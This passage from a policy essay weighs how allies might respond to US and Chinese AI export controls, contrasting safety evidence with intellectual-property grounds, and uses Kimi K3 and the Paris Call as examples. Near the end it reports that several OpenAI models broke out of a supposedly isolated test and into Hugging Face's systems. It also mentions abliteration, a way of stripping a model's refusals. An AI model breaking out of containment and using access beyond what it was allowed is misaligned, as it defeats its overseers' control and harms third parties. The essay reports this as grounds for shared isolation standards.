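A split into two blocs would require Beijing and Washington to carry out threats they have so far mostly held back. It could also happen more gradually, if Beijing stopped its laboratories from publishing weights while Washington tightened access to American models. Other countries would then end up with whichever supplier still served them.

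As of late 2026, the evidence best fits the mixed order. Developers in Japan and Singapore build on Chinese weights, while their governments work with Washington on chips. The British and American institutes have tested Kimi K3 together, but companies in both countries can still use it. The Paris Call also promises shared testing but contains no rules on which models anyone may buy.

This order could be fairly stable because it doesn't require governments to agree about China. Given the same test results, the Netherlands might bar Kimi K3 from power stations while Japan allowed it there with monitoring. But it relies on new test results, and governments would get fewer of them if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights or the United States again required licences for foreign access to its models.

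### Safety evidence or intellectual property

Allies would probably support a control based on safety evidence more readily than one meant to protect American intellectual property. Australia excluded Huawei on security grounds, and the allies that restricted DeepSeek in 2025 did so because of privacy or security concerns, not distillation. The Paris Call mentions abliteration, a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but not distillation.

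Allies have good reasons for this preference. A safer model protects their citizens, while penalties for distillation mainly protect the revenue of American laboratories and could deprive allied companies of a cheap supplier. Allies can also check safety evidence themselves. Britain could run the Kimi K3 tests on its own computers, but proof of distillation usually depends on records that only the American developer has.

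However, safety evidence alone is not enough to persuade allies to accept a control. The June 2026 directive was based partly on such evidence, but it still alarmed allies because it came without warning and treated them like everyone else. An ally is more likely to accept a control if it sees the evidence beforehand and its own defenders keep their access.

The evidence might also lead to rules that Washington would dislike. If governments agreed to restrict any model that completed the simulated network attack in at least one attempt out of ten, the rule would cover Kimi K3 and the strongest closed American models. The American developers could fairly reply that customers get their models with safeguards on. The governments would then have to test every model as customers receive it, which the joint assessment did not do for the American models.

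Models from allied countries can be dangerous too. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test that OpenAI thought it had isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the weak isolation and the decision to reduce the models' safeguards. A common standard for isolating dangerous tests might have prevented the break-in, but a rule against Chinese models would not have.

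The two justifications also lead to different limits. A safety rule can depend on how a model is used, so it could keep Kimi K3 out of a power station's control room and still let the machine maker draft manuals with a similar model. An objection that a developer copied an American model applies just as much to drafting manuals.
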